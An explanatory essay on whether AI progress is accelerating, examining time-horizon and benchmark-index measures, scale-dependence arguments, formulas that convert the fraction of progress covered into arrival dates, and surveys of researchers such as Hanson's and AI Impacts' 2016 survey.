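# Is AI progress accelerating, and what does acceleration do to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive?

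## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more each year, and researchers have long tried to forecast when machines will match people at most or all kinds of work. Such a forecast depends on how far AI still has to go, how fast it is improving, and whether that rate is changing. If progress is speeding up, a forecast that assumes a steady rate puts human-level AI too late. The size of the error depends on what has sped up and whether the speed-up lasts.

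"Human-level" needs a definition too. The large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider feasibility, not adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept this definition. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints an older questionnaire that defined HLMI less strictly, as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Machines could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so forecasts based on different definitions are not interchangeable.

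### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of AI is how capable the best systems are on a given date. A popular measure of it is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than the human expert, and it cannot necessarily do half of everything people do in two hours.

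The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of the results. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 3 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 12 hours. These horizons are levels, and the rate of progress is how much the level rises in a given time. Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon grew by 140 minutes in eight months, or 17.5 minutes a month. Acceleration is a rise in that rate. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by 9 hours in six months, or 90 minutes a month, about five times the earlier rate.

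But one can also count doublings. From 40 minutes to 3 hours is 2.2 doublings in eight months, or 0.27 a month, and from 3 hours to 12 is two doublings in six months, or 0.33 a month. By that count progress sped up by less than a quarter. The same three models show a fivefold acceleration in minutes and a slight one in doublings, and neither calculation contains a mistake. (Three models are far too few to establish a trend in any case.)

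### Why the answer depends on the scale

Whether steady doubling counts as acceleration depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every six months. It reaches 4 hours after one year and 16 after two, so it gains 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second. This growth appears as a steepening curve on an ordinary chart, but as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height. If the horizon is h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then the horizon in hours rises at a rate of (ln 2/T) · h(t), which grows as h grows, while its base-2 logarithm rises at a constant rate of 1/T.

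METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the original data the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. Whether that counts as acceleration depends on convention. Analysts mostly work with the logarithm, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does, and by that convention the horizon accelerates only if the doubling time shortens. If the logarithm itself grows exponentially, the horizon in hours grows double-exponentially.

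Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends on the choice of curve as well as the choice of axis. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and puts its steepest point at 6 June 2025, after which gains in hours should shrink, although it says a plateau is not certain. METR generally objects to such fits because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The next major result favoured METR's view. Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had twice the horizon of the model that had led two months earlier.

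### The case that capability has no natural unit

Another measure often used in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. A single benchmark can't track long trends, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The researchers assume that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α(C − D), and find the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score corresponds to human level.

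Effective compute measures what goes into a model. It is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In an example from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a model trained with twice the computation, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these can show whether AI in general is accelerating. Comparing rates requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every unit is the same amount of the thing being measured. Saying "twice as much" also requires a true zero, which Kelvin has but Celsius lacks. Test scores have neither property as measures of ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50%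 better. Benchmarks likewise rank models without measuring the size of the gaps between them.

Lewis argues that the ECI has the same problem, because the spacing of its scores comes from the S-shaped function that Epoch AI assumes. A straight line cut off at both ends fits the data about equally well, though Lewis admits that using it would change the chart's details more than its overall shape. A more serious worry is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the measure changes along with the models. A model with ten times as much effective compute is also not necessarily ten times as capable.

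Time horizons do have a real zero and meaningful ratios. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, an increase of 426 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one version update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential gains in task length. The example is a little unfair, as Lewis partly concedes, because at an 80% success rate the same step was only 40% as large as all the progress before it.

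Two measures of capability can rank models in the same order while one shows progress speeding up and the other shows it slowing down. Let x be one measure and y = f(x) the other, where f is increasing. The acceleration of y is f′(x) times the acceleration of x, plus f″(x) times the square of x's rate of change. The second term is positive where f curves upward and negative where it curves downward, so it can give y's acceleration the opposite sign from x's.

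Some disagree with how far Lewis takes this. Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it grants that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes benchmark scores on much the same grounds as Lewis but counts time horizons among the measures with natural units. Lewis seems right about "capability" as such, but the argument is much weaker against a claim about a named measure, such as "the doubling time has halved", because that claim is true or false regardless of what capability is.

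Long horizons are also getting hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite was unreliable above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported both rapid improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it.

### What one can say without a natural unit

None of this affects rankings, nor does it affect the dates of milestones, since a model either can or cannot yet do a particular thing. One can also compare a measure with its own past values. A slope of 30 ECI points a year means nothing by itself, but if the slope used to be 15, the rate of progress on that index has doubled, and it would still have doubled if Epoch AI had chosen other values for its two reference models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach with AECI,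 Anthropic's internal version of the index.

Another way is to count how many years of earlier progress now fit into one. In its 2025 study, METR asked forecasters about a "3X acceleration", meaning that four months would bring as much progress as a year used to. Specifically, it asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Expressing progress in years removes the arbitrary unit but still assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal steps of progress, so a sceptic like Lewis can still object to that assumption.

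Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad option, because people care about money directly. But total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's growth speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the growth of AI revenue has drifted towards tenfold a year as Anthropic, which grows faster than OpenAI, becomes a larger part of the total. If one firm has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

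### Four patterns that share one name

Even when people agree on a measure, they use "acceleration" for quite different patterns of growth. The table below shows how long an invented index that has been rising by 10 points a year would take to reach a nearer and a more distant target under each pattern.

| Pattern | Years to gain 60 points | Years to gain 120 points |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration: 10 points every year | 6 | 12 |
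| One-off jump: 10 points at once, then 10 a year | 5 | 11 |
| Lasting trend break: 20 points a year from now on | 3 | 6 |
| Gradual speeding-up: 10 points in the first year, 15 in the second, 20 in the third, and so on | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Compounding: each 10 points takes two-thirds as long as the 10 before | 2.7 | just under 3 |

A one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, here one year. A temporary speed-up has the same effect, but it builds up gradually. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* considers the possibility that horizons doubled every 3.5 months during 2024 and 2025 and then go back to doubling every seven months. Horizons would remain about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old pace, but they would grow no faster than they did before the speed-up.

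A lasting trend break shortens the wait by a fixed proportion, so it saves more time when the target is further away. If progress instead keeps speeding up gradually, even the new pace is an underestimate, and a seemingly small speed-up can have drastic results. A comment on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes seven months, the infinite series of doublings takes 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the horizon passes every finite length in under six years. The commenter reasons that an AI able to do ten-year tasks with near-perfect reliability should hardly need four more doublings before it can do 160-year tasks.

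Compounding acceleration can follow the same curve as gradual acceleration, but it has a different cause. It happens when better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, and it can continue until something else runs short, whereas acceleration driven by companies spending more each year stops when the spending levels off. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes such a feedback loop, but also says that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A feedback loop can therefore exist without producing compounding acceleration.

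In the table, the gradual and compounding cases both gain 10 points in the first year, as does the case with no acceleration. Real data are noisier and, early on, often fit several patterns. Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on each of its measures and could not settle on one growth rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep fit the points quite well, whereas METR had emphasised a faster trend.

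### Past speed-up and future speed-up

Someone can believe that AI progress has sped up without expecting it to speed up further. They might accept that horizons grew unusually fast in 2024 and 2025 but still expect a return to the older trend. METR said in 2025 that even maintaining the existing rate required a potentially unsustainable pace of investment. In its small study, eight specialists gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, while ten people with strong records in general forecasting gave a median of 8%. Past trends cannot replace these judgements about the future.

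*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) runs separate calculations for the two beliefs. One assumes that progress continues at its recent, faster pace, with no further speedup from automation. Another assumes that the pace keeps rising as AI does a growing share of the research. The second gives earlier dates, but the paper calls the first "a big update" on its own.

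## From fraction covered to arrival date

One way to forecast human-level AI is to estimate how much of the distance the field has covered and how long that took. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson proposed asking this of researchers with 20 years in their field and extrapolating from their answers. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) raises the possibility that judging past progress this way is more accurate than predicting an arrival date directly, because people who predict when their own project will finish are usually far too optimistic.

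Converting the fraction of the distance covered into an arrival date is easy as long as the rate of progress stays constant, but once progress has sped up, the same description of the past can mean that either 30 or 135 years remain.

### The constant-rate formula

Suppose a field has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in T years, at a constant rate. It moves f/T of the distance each year and has 1 − f left, so the time left is

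(1 − f) ÷ (f/T) = T(1 − f)/f.

A field that covered 10% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years moved half a percentage point a year, and at that rate the other 90 points will take 180 years. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, gets the same result in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* by dividing the 20 years by 10% to get 200 years in total, then subtracting the 20 already gone.

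The fraction measures progress from where the field stood at the start of the period, not from the field's beginnings. If a field was halfway to human level when a respondent joined, and 20 years later it has reached 55%, it has covered 10% of the distance that remained. At that pace, the other 90% would take another 180 years. A respondent who misreads the question and answers 55% will appear to expect human-level ability in 16 years.

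### Adding acceleration

AI Impacts warns that these estimates are too late if progress is accelerating and continues to accelerate. To see how much too late, we can split the T years into halves and suppose the second half brought k times as much progress as the first. The first half then covered f/(1 + k) of the distance and the second covered kf/(1 + k).

Suppose the speed-up has stopped, and the field will keep moving at the average rate of the second half. That half lasted T/2 years, so the rate is 2kf/((1 + k)T) a year. Dividing the remaining distance by it gives

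T(1 − f)/f × (1 + k)/(2k),

which is the constant-rate figure times a correction. With 10% covered in 20 years, k = 1.5 cuts the 180 years to 150, and k = 2 cuts them to 135. The correction never falls below one half, however large k is, because the second half can at most have produced all the progress, at twice the average rate. A speed-up that has stopped therefore can't bring this date closer than 90 years.

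Now suppose the rate keeps growing exponentially. Let it be r(t) = r₀e^(gt), where t = 0 is today and g is the growth rate. The rate at any moment in the second half is e^(gT/2) times the rate T/2 years earlier, so k = e^(gT/2), which means

g = 2 ln(k)/T.

Progress over a period is the area under the rate curve. Over the past T years that area is (r₀/g)(1 − e^(−gT)), and since e^(gT) = k²,

f = (r₀/g)(1 − 1/k²).

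Over the next s years the field will cover (r₀/g)(e^(gs) − 1), which has to equal the remaining 1 − f. Dividing this by the equation for f removes r₀, and solving for s gives

s = (1/g) · ln[1 + ((1 − f)/f)(1 − 1/k²)].

*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) derives an equivalent formula for how long a fixed stock of a resource lasts when consumption grows by a fixed percentage each year. The remaining distance here corresponds to the stock.

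In the running example, k = 1.5 means the rate grows by about 4% a year. The expression in square brackets then equals 6, and the time left is about 44 years. With k = 2, the rate grows by about 7% a year and the time left is about 30 years. The table gives the years left for other fractions, always with T = 20. If the same progress had taken 10 years, every entry would be half as large.

| Covered in 20 years | No speed-up | k = 1.5, stopped | k = 1.5, continuing | k = 2, stopped | k = 2, continuing |
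|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 1,650 | 99 | 1,485 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 317 | 60 | 285 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 150 | 44 | 135 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 67 | 29 | 60 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 17 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

If progress covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, with twice as much in the second half as in the first, the rest could take 135, 97, 53 or 30 years, depending on how the rate rose and what it does next. The 135 years for k = 2 assumes that the rate jumped at the midpoint and has been constant since. If the rate instead rose smoothly, by a fixed percentage each year, it is now above its average for the second half, and holding it steady from here gives 97 years. If it keeps rising by that percentage, the rest takes 30 years. If the rate has been rising by a fixed amount each year and continues to do so, the rest takes 53 years.

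### How sensitive the date is

The fraction covered does not fix an arrival date by itself, and knowing that progress got faster helps little without knowing by how much. If a field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, and each decade brings k times as much progress as the one before, the time remaining is 180 years for k = 1, 99 for k = 1.1, about 30 for k = 2 and 20 for k = 3. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to k when acceleration is slight. Few people could say from memory whether the past decade brought 10% more progress than the decade before it, yet that difference shortens the forecast by nearly half. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked researchers which half of their time in the field had seen faster progress, but not how much faster.

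Errors in the fraction also change the forecast most when the fraction is small. At a constant rate, a researcher who answers 5% instead of 10% adds 200 years to the forecast, while one who answers 45% instead of 50% adds a little over four. The effect is smaller if acceleration continues. Each halving of a small fraction then adds roughly T ln(2)/(2 ln k) years, or 10 years in the example with k = 2, whereas at a constant rate it more than doubles the wait. But the forecast then depends heavily on the assumption that acceleration will continue. With k = 2, that assumption shortens the forecast by about 246 years for a field that has covered 5% and by about 15 months for one that has covered 80%.

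The formula also works when progress is slowing (k below 1), but sometimes it has no solution. If the rate of progress shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, total future progress is finite and may be less than the remaining distance. The formula has no solution when k is at or below √(1 − f). For a field 10% of the way to human level, that threshold is about 0.95. If such a field made 6% less progress in the second decade than in the first, and the decline continued at the same rate, it would never reach human level.

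### A case where the distance was known

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, shows how much acceleration can change an arrival date when everyone agrees on how much work there is to do. The project began in 1990. In October 1998, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reported in a five-year plan that only about 6% of the sequence was complete. At that rate, the remaining 94% would have taken about 125 more years, until the 2120s. NHGRI aimed to finish by the end of 2003. In April 2003, the consortium announced a sequence that covered 92% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*.

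Constant-rate extrapolation failed badly here. The exponential formula would have done well only with a very large k, because to get from 6% to 92% in four and a half years, the project must have produced about 11 times as much sequence in its second four years as in its first four. The planners relied on neither formula. They knew what technology they had and planned to expand sequencing capacity two- to threefold.

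The futurist Ray Kurzweil likes to use the Human Genome Project as an example of exponential growth. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) reports that he tells audiences only 1% was done after seven years, and that seven yearly doublings then brought it to 100%. The broad lesson is right, but the official figures don't fit yearly doubling so neatly. The 1998 figure was 6%, while doubling from 1% in 1997 would have given 2%.

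The end of the genome project fits a doubling curve even worse. On such a curve, the last half of the work takes one year, but the last 8% of the genome took another 19 years, until March 2022, because it included highly repetitive stretches that the project's methods could not read accurately. How much this matters for AI depends on the definition of human level. The 92% complete genome was already very useful, and an AI that could do 92% of tasks would be too, but HLMI as the large surveys define it requires every task.

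### Whether there is one distance, and whether anyone knows it

The length of the genome gave the project a clear denominator, but AI has nothing comparable. Google researchers write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that it is still unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means human-level AI.) They propose a list of abilities to test and a way to compare the results with people's.

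*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calculates a percentage. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

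In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati combines the same ten scores using a family of averages that penalise low scores to increasing degrees. The geometric mean gives GPT-5 16% and the harmonic mean gives it 0%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over the whole family, gives GPT-5 24%, up from 7% for GPT-4.

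These choices have a large effect on the date. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years apart. If scores kept rising at the rate seen between them, the plain average would reach 100% in early 2029 and Fourati's preferred measure in 2036. The harmonic mean was zero for both models, so it gives no date. The models and test results are the same in each case, so the dates differ only because of the choice of measure. These dates are not forecasts, since they rest on two models that newer ones have overtaken.

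Fourati's measure also has weaknesses. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to nearly 40%. The measure can also jump when only one ability improves. Fourati calculates that raising just the memory score from 0% to 30% would lift the overall score substantially, which would look like a burst of acceleration. Still, Fourati's basic objection seems right if the target is a machine that can do everything people can, because being good at algebra doesn't make up for lacking memory.

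The same problem arises when researchers estimate progress in their own subfields. Hanson's respondents placed their subfields anywhere from less than 1% of the way to human level to already past it. Suppose one subfield has covered 1% of the distance in 20 years and another has covered 19%. Their average is 10%, which implies 180 more years at a constant rate. But the first subfield would need 1,980 more years and the second 85, so if human-level AI requires both, it would take 1,980 years.

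AI Impacts uses the median subfield to represent AI as a whole, but notes that human-level AI could arrive earlier than this suggests, because a few fast-moving subfields might be enough for people to regard the result as human-level, or later, because an essential subfield might not exist yet. Hanson asked about fields as people defined them 20 years earlier, because anyone defining them in hindsight can pick the areas that did well. This avoids that bias but leaves out any newer field that turned out to matter.

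### Whether future effort will resemble past effort

The money, people and computing power that go into AI have grown, so even a constant rate of progress may have taken increasing effort. Anyone who extrapolates past progress is implicitly assuming that this growth will continue.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with fewer inputs. The median answer was 30% less with half the researcher effort, 40% less with half the funding, 40% less with half the work on training data, and 50% less with half the progress in algorithms. If these guesses are roughly right, the rate of progress depends heavily on the inputs, and forecasters would learn more by estimating how long the inputs can keep growing than by refining the estimate of f.

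The assumption is hard to believe over long periods. The same questionnaire described computing hardware as having become 20 times cheaper in ten years. If 180 more years of progress at the old rate need hardware to keep getting cheaper at that pace, it would end up about 10²³ times cheaper, which is implausible either as a prediction about hardware or as an estimate of what human-level AI requires. If hardware prices stop falling much sooner and nothing else makes up for it, progress should slow and human-level AI should arrive even later than the constant-rate date. If far less computation is enough, the field was further along than the 10% suggested. A similar question applies to extrapolations of time horizons and to the exponential formula, which needs something to keep raising the rate by 4% or 7% a year.

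### Counting acceleration twice

The formulas only work if f and k come from the same scale, but a respondent may use a different scale for each. For example, an invented measure of ability might start at 1, double every two years and reach human level at 1,024, which takes 20 years. After 10 years the measure is at 32, with 10 years to go.

Two researchers can describe the field's progress in ways that sound incompatible and still both reach the correct answer of 10 years. One measures progress in ordinary units, finds that the field has covered 3% of the distance and made 5.7 times as much progress in the last five years as in the five before, and applies the exponential formula. The other counts doublings, finds that the field is halfway there and moving at a constant rate, and uses the constant-rate formula.

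Mixing the scales makes the forecast wrong. A respondent might count doublings when judging the distance, and answer 50%, but use ordinary units when judging the speed, and answer that progress has become 5.7 times faster. The exponential formula then gives 2 years instead of 10. This counts the acceleration twice, because a scale of doublings already allows for it.

The opposite mixture leaves the acceleration out entirely. Grace suggests that respondents may think of the distance in ordinary units but not regard steady exponential growth as acceleration. In the example, such a person would answer 3% and "no acceleration", and the constant-rate formula would give 320 years. Grace offers this as one possible reason why forecasts based on the fraction covered were so much later than researchers' direct predictions.

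The 2016 survey provides a little evidence about which scale researchers use. AI Impacts asked them how much less progress there would have been if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper in a decade instead of 20 times. The answer would be 75% if progress rises in proportion to the computation that a dollar buys, and about 46% if it rises with the logarithm of that amount. The median answer was 50%, much closer to the logarithmic figure. The wording may have encouraged this, since the question pointed out that a fivefold fall is about half as far as a twentyfold fall on a log scale. Fifty percent is also a natural answer for someone who is unsure, and only 64 people answered.

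If researchers do think this way, steady exponential growth in computing feels to them like steady progress, and those who report acceleration mean a speed-up beyond that growth. The exponential formula would then be safe to use if they judged the distance covered on the same scale, but the 2016 questionnaire included no question about the scale they used. Grace also lists a simpler explanation for the odd results, that estimating the fraction is hopelessly difficult and the answers are meaningless.

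## Surveys that ask how far the field has come

Hanson first answered the question himself. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went to a conference on uncertainty in AI and compared it with the field he remembered from 21 years earlier. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% relevant to a notable event in the video. Hanson guessed that probability-related AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in 20 years, with no noticeable speed-up. He thought progress had arguably slowed over 30 years, because Judea Pearl's classic 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

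Hanson wanted an outside view, which is a forecast based on past rates of progress rather than on a picture of how the remaining work will go. Experts with 20 years in a field have watched its progress, but to give a date they have to imagine discoveries that nobody has made yet. The forecast still depends on a guess about the total distance to human-level AI, though, and experience helps less with that. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports much the same view.

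### Fifteen answers

Over the next five years, Hanson put his question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. The last column of the table shows the constant-rate formula's result for each answer.

| Subfield | Respondent and year | Covered in 20 years | Change of speed | Human level at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI | Conference attendees, 2012 | 5–10% | None | 2192–2392 |
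| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | – | After 3990 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | – | 2093 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | – | – |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
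| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | – | 2395 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster, last 2–3 years only | 2395 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | Already past human level | – | – |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster, last 5 years | 2196 |
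| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster, last 5 years only | 2396 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | – | After 5990 |

Nine of the fifteen answers lie between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts extrapolated the answers to a median of 372 years from 2020, which matches Mitchell's answer. Her 5% implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020. Hers is also the middle answer of the fifteen if the two for constraint satisfaction count as the earliest. If she had said 10%, the median would have dropped to about 240 years (taking the conference attendees' answer as 7.5%).

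AI Impacts counts four answers that progress was accelerating, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing, with no answer in the other six cases. The summary in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one person who saw acceleration, probably because AI Impacts didn't update the summary as it added later answers to the table. AI Impacts first published that page in December 2014. By January 2015, six answers covered speed, and only Dollar's reported acceleration.

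The next three people to comment on speed all reported acceleration in the last few years, which puts its start somewhere between 2011 and 2013. Around that time, deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) began to win image recognition contests. The people Hanson asked in 2012 could hardly have noticed the acceleration yet, so the two tallies are compatible, and the order of the answers is more informative than the final count of four in nine.

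A late speed-up like this barely shows in a 20-year total, but it can change the forecast a lot. Suppose robotics covered Legault's 5% at one rate for 15 years and at three times that rate for the last five. It would now be moving half a percentage point a year and would need 190 more years to cover the rest, while the constant-rate formula gives 380.

The survey's sample is weak. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, listed it among surveys that did not select participants by any objective criterion, and described the respondents as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". The answers also weren't fully independent. Peter Norvig of Google spoke to Hanson after hearing him give a talk, and answered by agreeing with Cardie and Faltings. AI Impacts could not fit Norvig's reply into its table.

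### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016 AI Impacts and several academic researchers asked a more systematic sample a similar question. They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Each person received a random subset of the questions, and 111 answered the one about how far the field had come.

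The question defined three levels of progress in the area where the respondent had worked longest. Level A was where the area stood when the respondent started, and level B was where it stood at the time of the survey. Level C was where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Respondents estimated the distance from A to B as a fraction of the distance from A to C.

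Level C is a much lower bar than HLMI. It is also a strange one for some of the areas that respondents named, such as optimisation and manifold learning, where computers have always done most of the work and it's hard to say what human-level ability would mean.

AI Impacts dropped the four of 111 answers that were 100% or more and extrapolated each of the remaining 107 at a constant rate. Leaving out areas that were already finished pushes the median later, but four answers can't move it far.

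| Sample | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's respondents | 15 | 372 | 2392 |

67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. This is much stronger agreement than Hanson found, but it covers a much shorter period. Grace and colleagues give a median career length of six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Those years fall almost entirely within the speed-up that Hanson's later respondents described.

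AI Impacts also split the answers by how broad the area was. The median was 32 years for people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole, and 44 years for those who named a narrower area, such as robotics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human-level machine learning requires human-level performance in each of its parts.

The counts behind this comparison are wrong or at least unexplained. AI Impacts reports 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, but it used only 107 answers. The groups by experience do add up to 107 (69 and 38). The repeated 69 may be a copying mistake, or AI Impacts may have counted some answers as both broad and narrow. Until someone recounts the data, the 12-year difference deserves little weight.

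### Why the two samples differ tenfold

Respondents' length of service accounts for more than half of the gap between 36 and 372 years, measured as a ratio. Counting only the respondents to the 2016 survey who meet Hanson's 20-year minimum raises its median from 36 years to 142, nearly a fourfold increase. That leaves a factor of 2.6 to explain.

AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans' answers imply later dates. Most of the progress may have come recently, so that veterans are averaging a few fast years with many slow ones, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. For forecasting, the newcomers' shorter record is the better guide if the recent pace lasts, and the veterans' average is better if that pace was temporary.

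The published medians allow a rough test of the first explanation. A median of 36 years from 2020 is 40 years from the survey. Someone with six years in an area gets that result by answering 13%, because 6 ÷ 0.13 is 46 years in total, with 40 of them still to come. The veterans' median is 146 years from the survey, which someone with 20 years in an area gets by answering 12%. The two answers are nearly the same, even though the second covers more than three times as many years of experience.

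Suppose both people are right about the same area. Then by 2016 it had come 12% of the way from where it stood in 1996 and 13% of the way from where it stood in 2010, which is possible only if it made no progress between 1996 and 2010. Machine learning clearly sped up in the 2010s, but it was also progressing before then, so real acceleration can explain only part of the difference between newcomers and veterans.

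Another explanation is that many people say they have seen about an eighth of the progress needed, however long they have been working. With that answer, the constant-rate formula gives a remaining time of seven times the length of the respondent's career, which is 42 years for a six-year career and 140 for a 20-year one. These figures are very close to the survey's results. If this is what happened, the differences between the experience groups reflect the lengths of respondents' careers more than progress in AI, and Hanson's 20-year rule guaranteed a distant date.

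This test is crude, because the medians mix people with different lengths of service and only eight people had 20 years or more. But direct predictions of HLMI support the same suspicion. If veterans really thought AI had further to go, they would probably predict later dates, but they don't. In a regression by Grace and colleagues, forecasts were about 10% longer for each standard deviation of seniority, a difference well within what chance could produce. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports no significant effect of time in the field in 2023. The comparison isn't perfect, since HLMI concerns all tasks and the fraction question concerns one area. Still, experience strongly affects answers to the fraction question but not HLMI forecasts, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the question itself.

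Veterans may also have come to think that human-level AI requires more than they once believed. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that as AI masters challenges such as image recognition and the bar exam, people's idea of what human-level AI involves expands. A researcher who thought in 1996 that there were 100 problems to solve, and who has since seen the field solve 20 but discover another 100, would say the field has come 10% of the way, not 20%. Someone who joined in 2010 started with the longer list and has seen it grow less.

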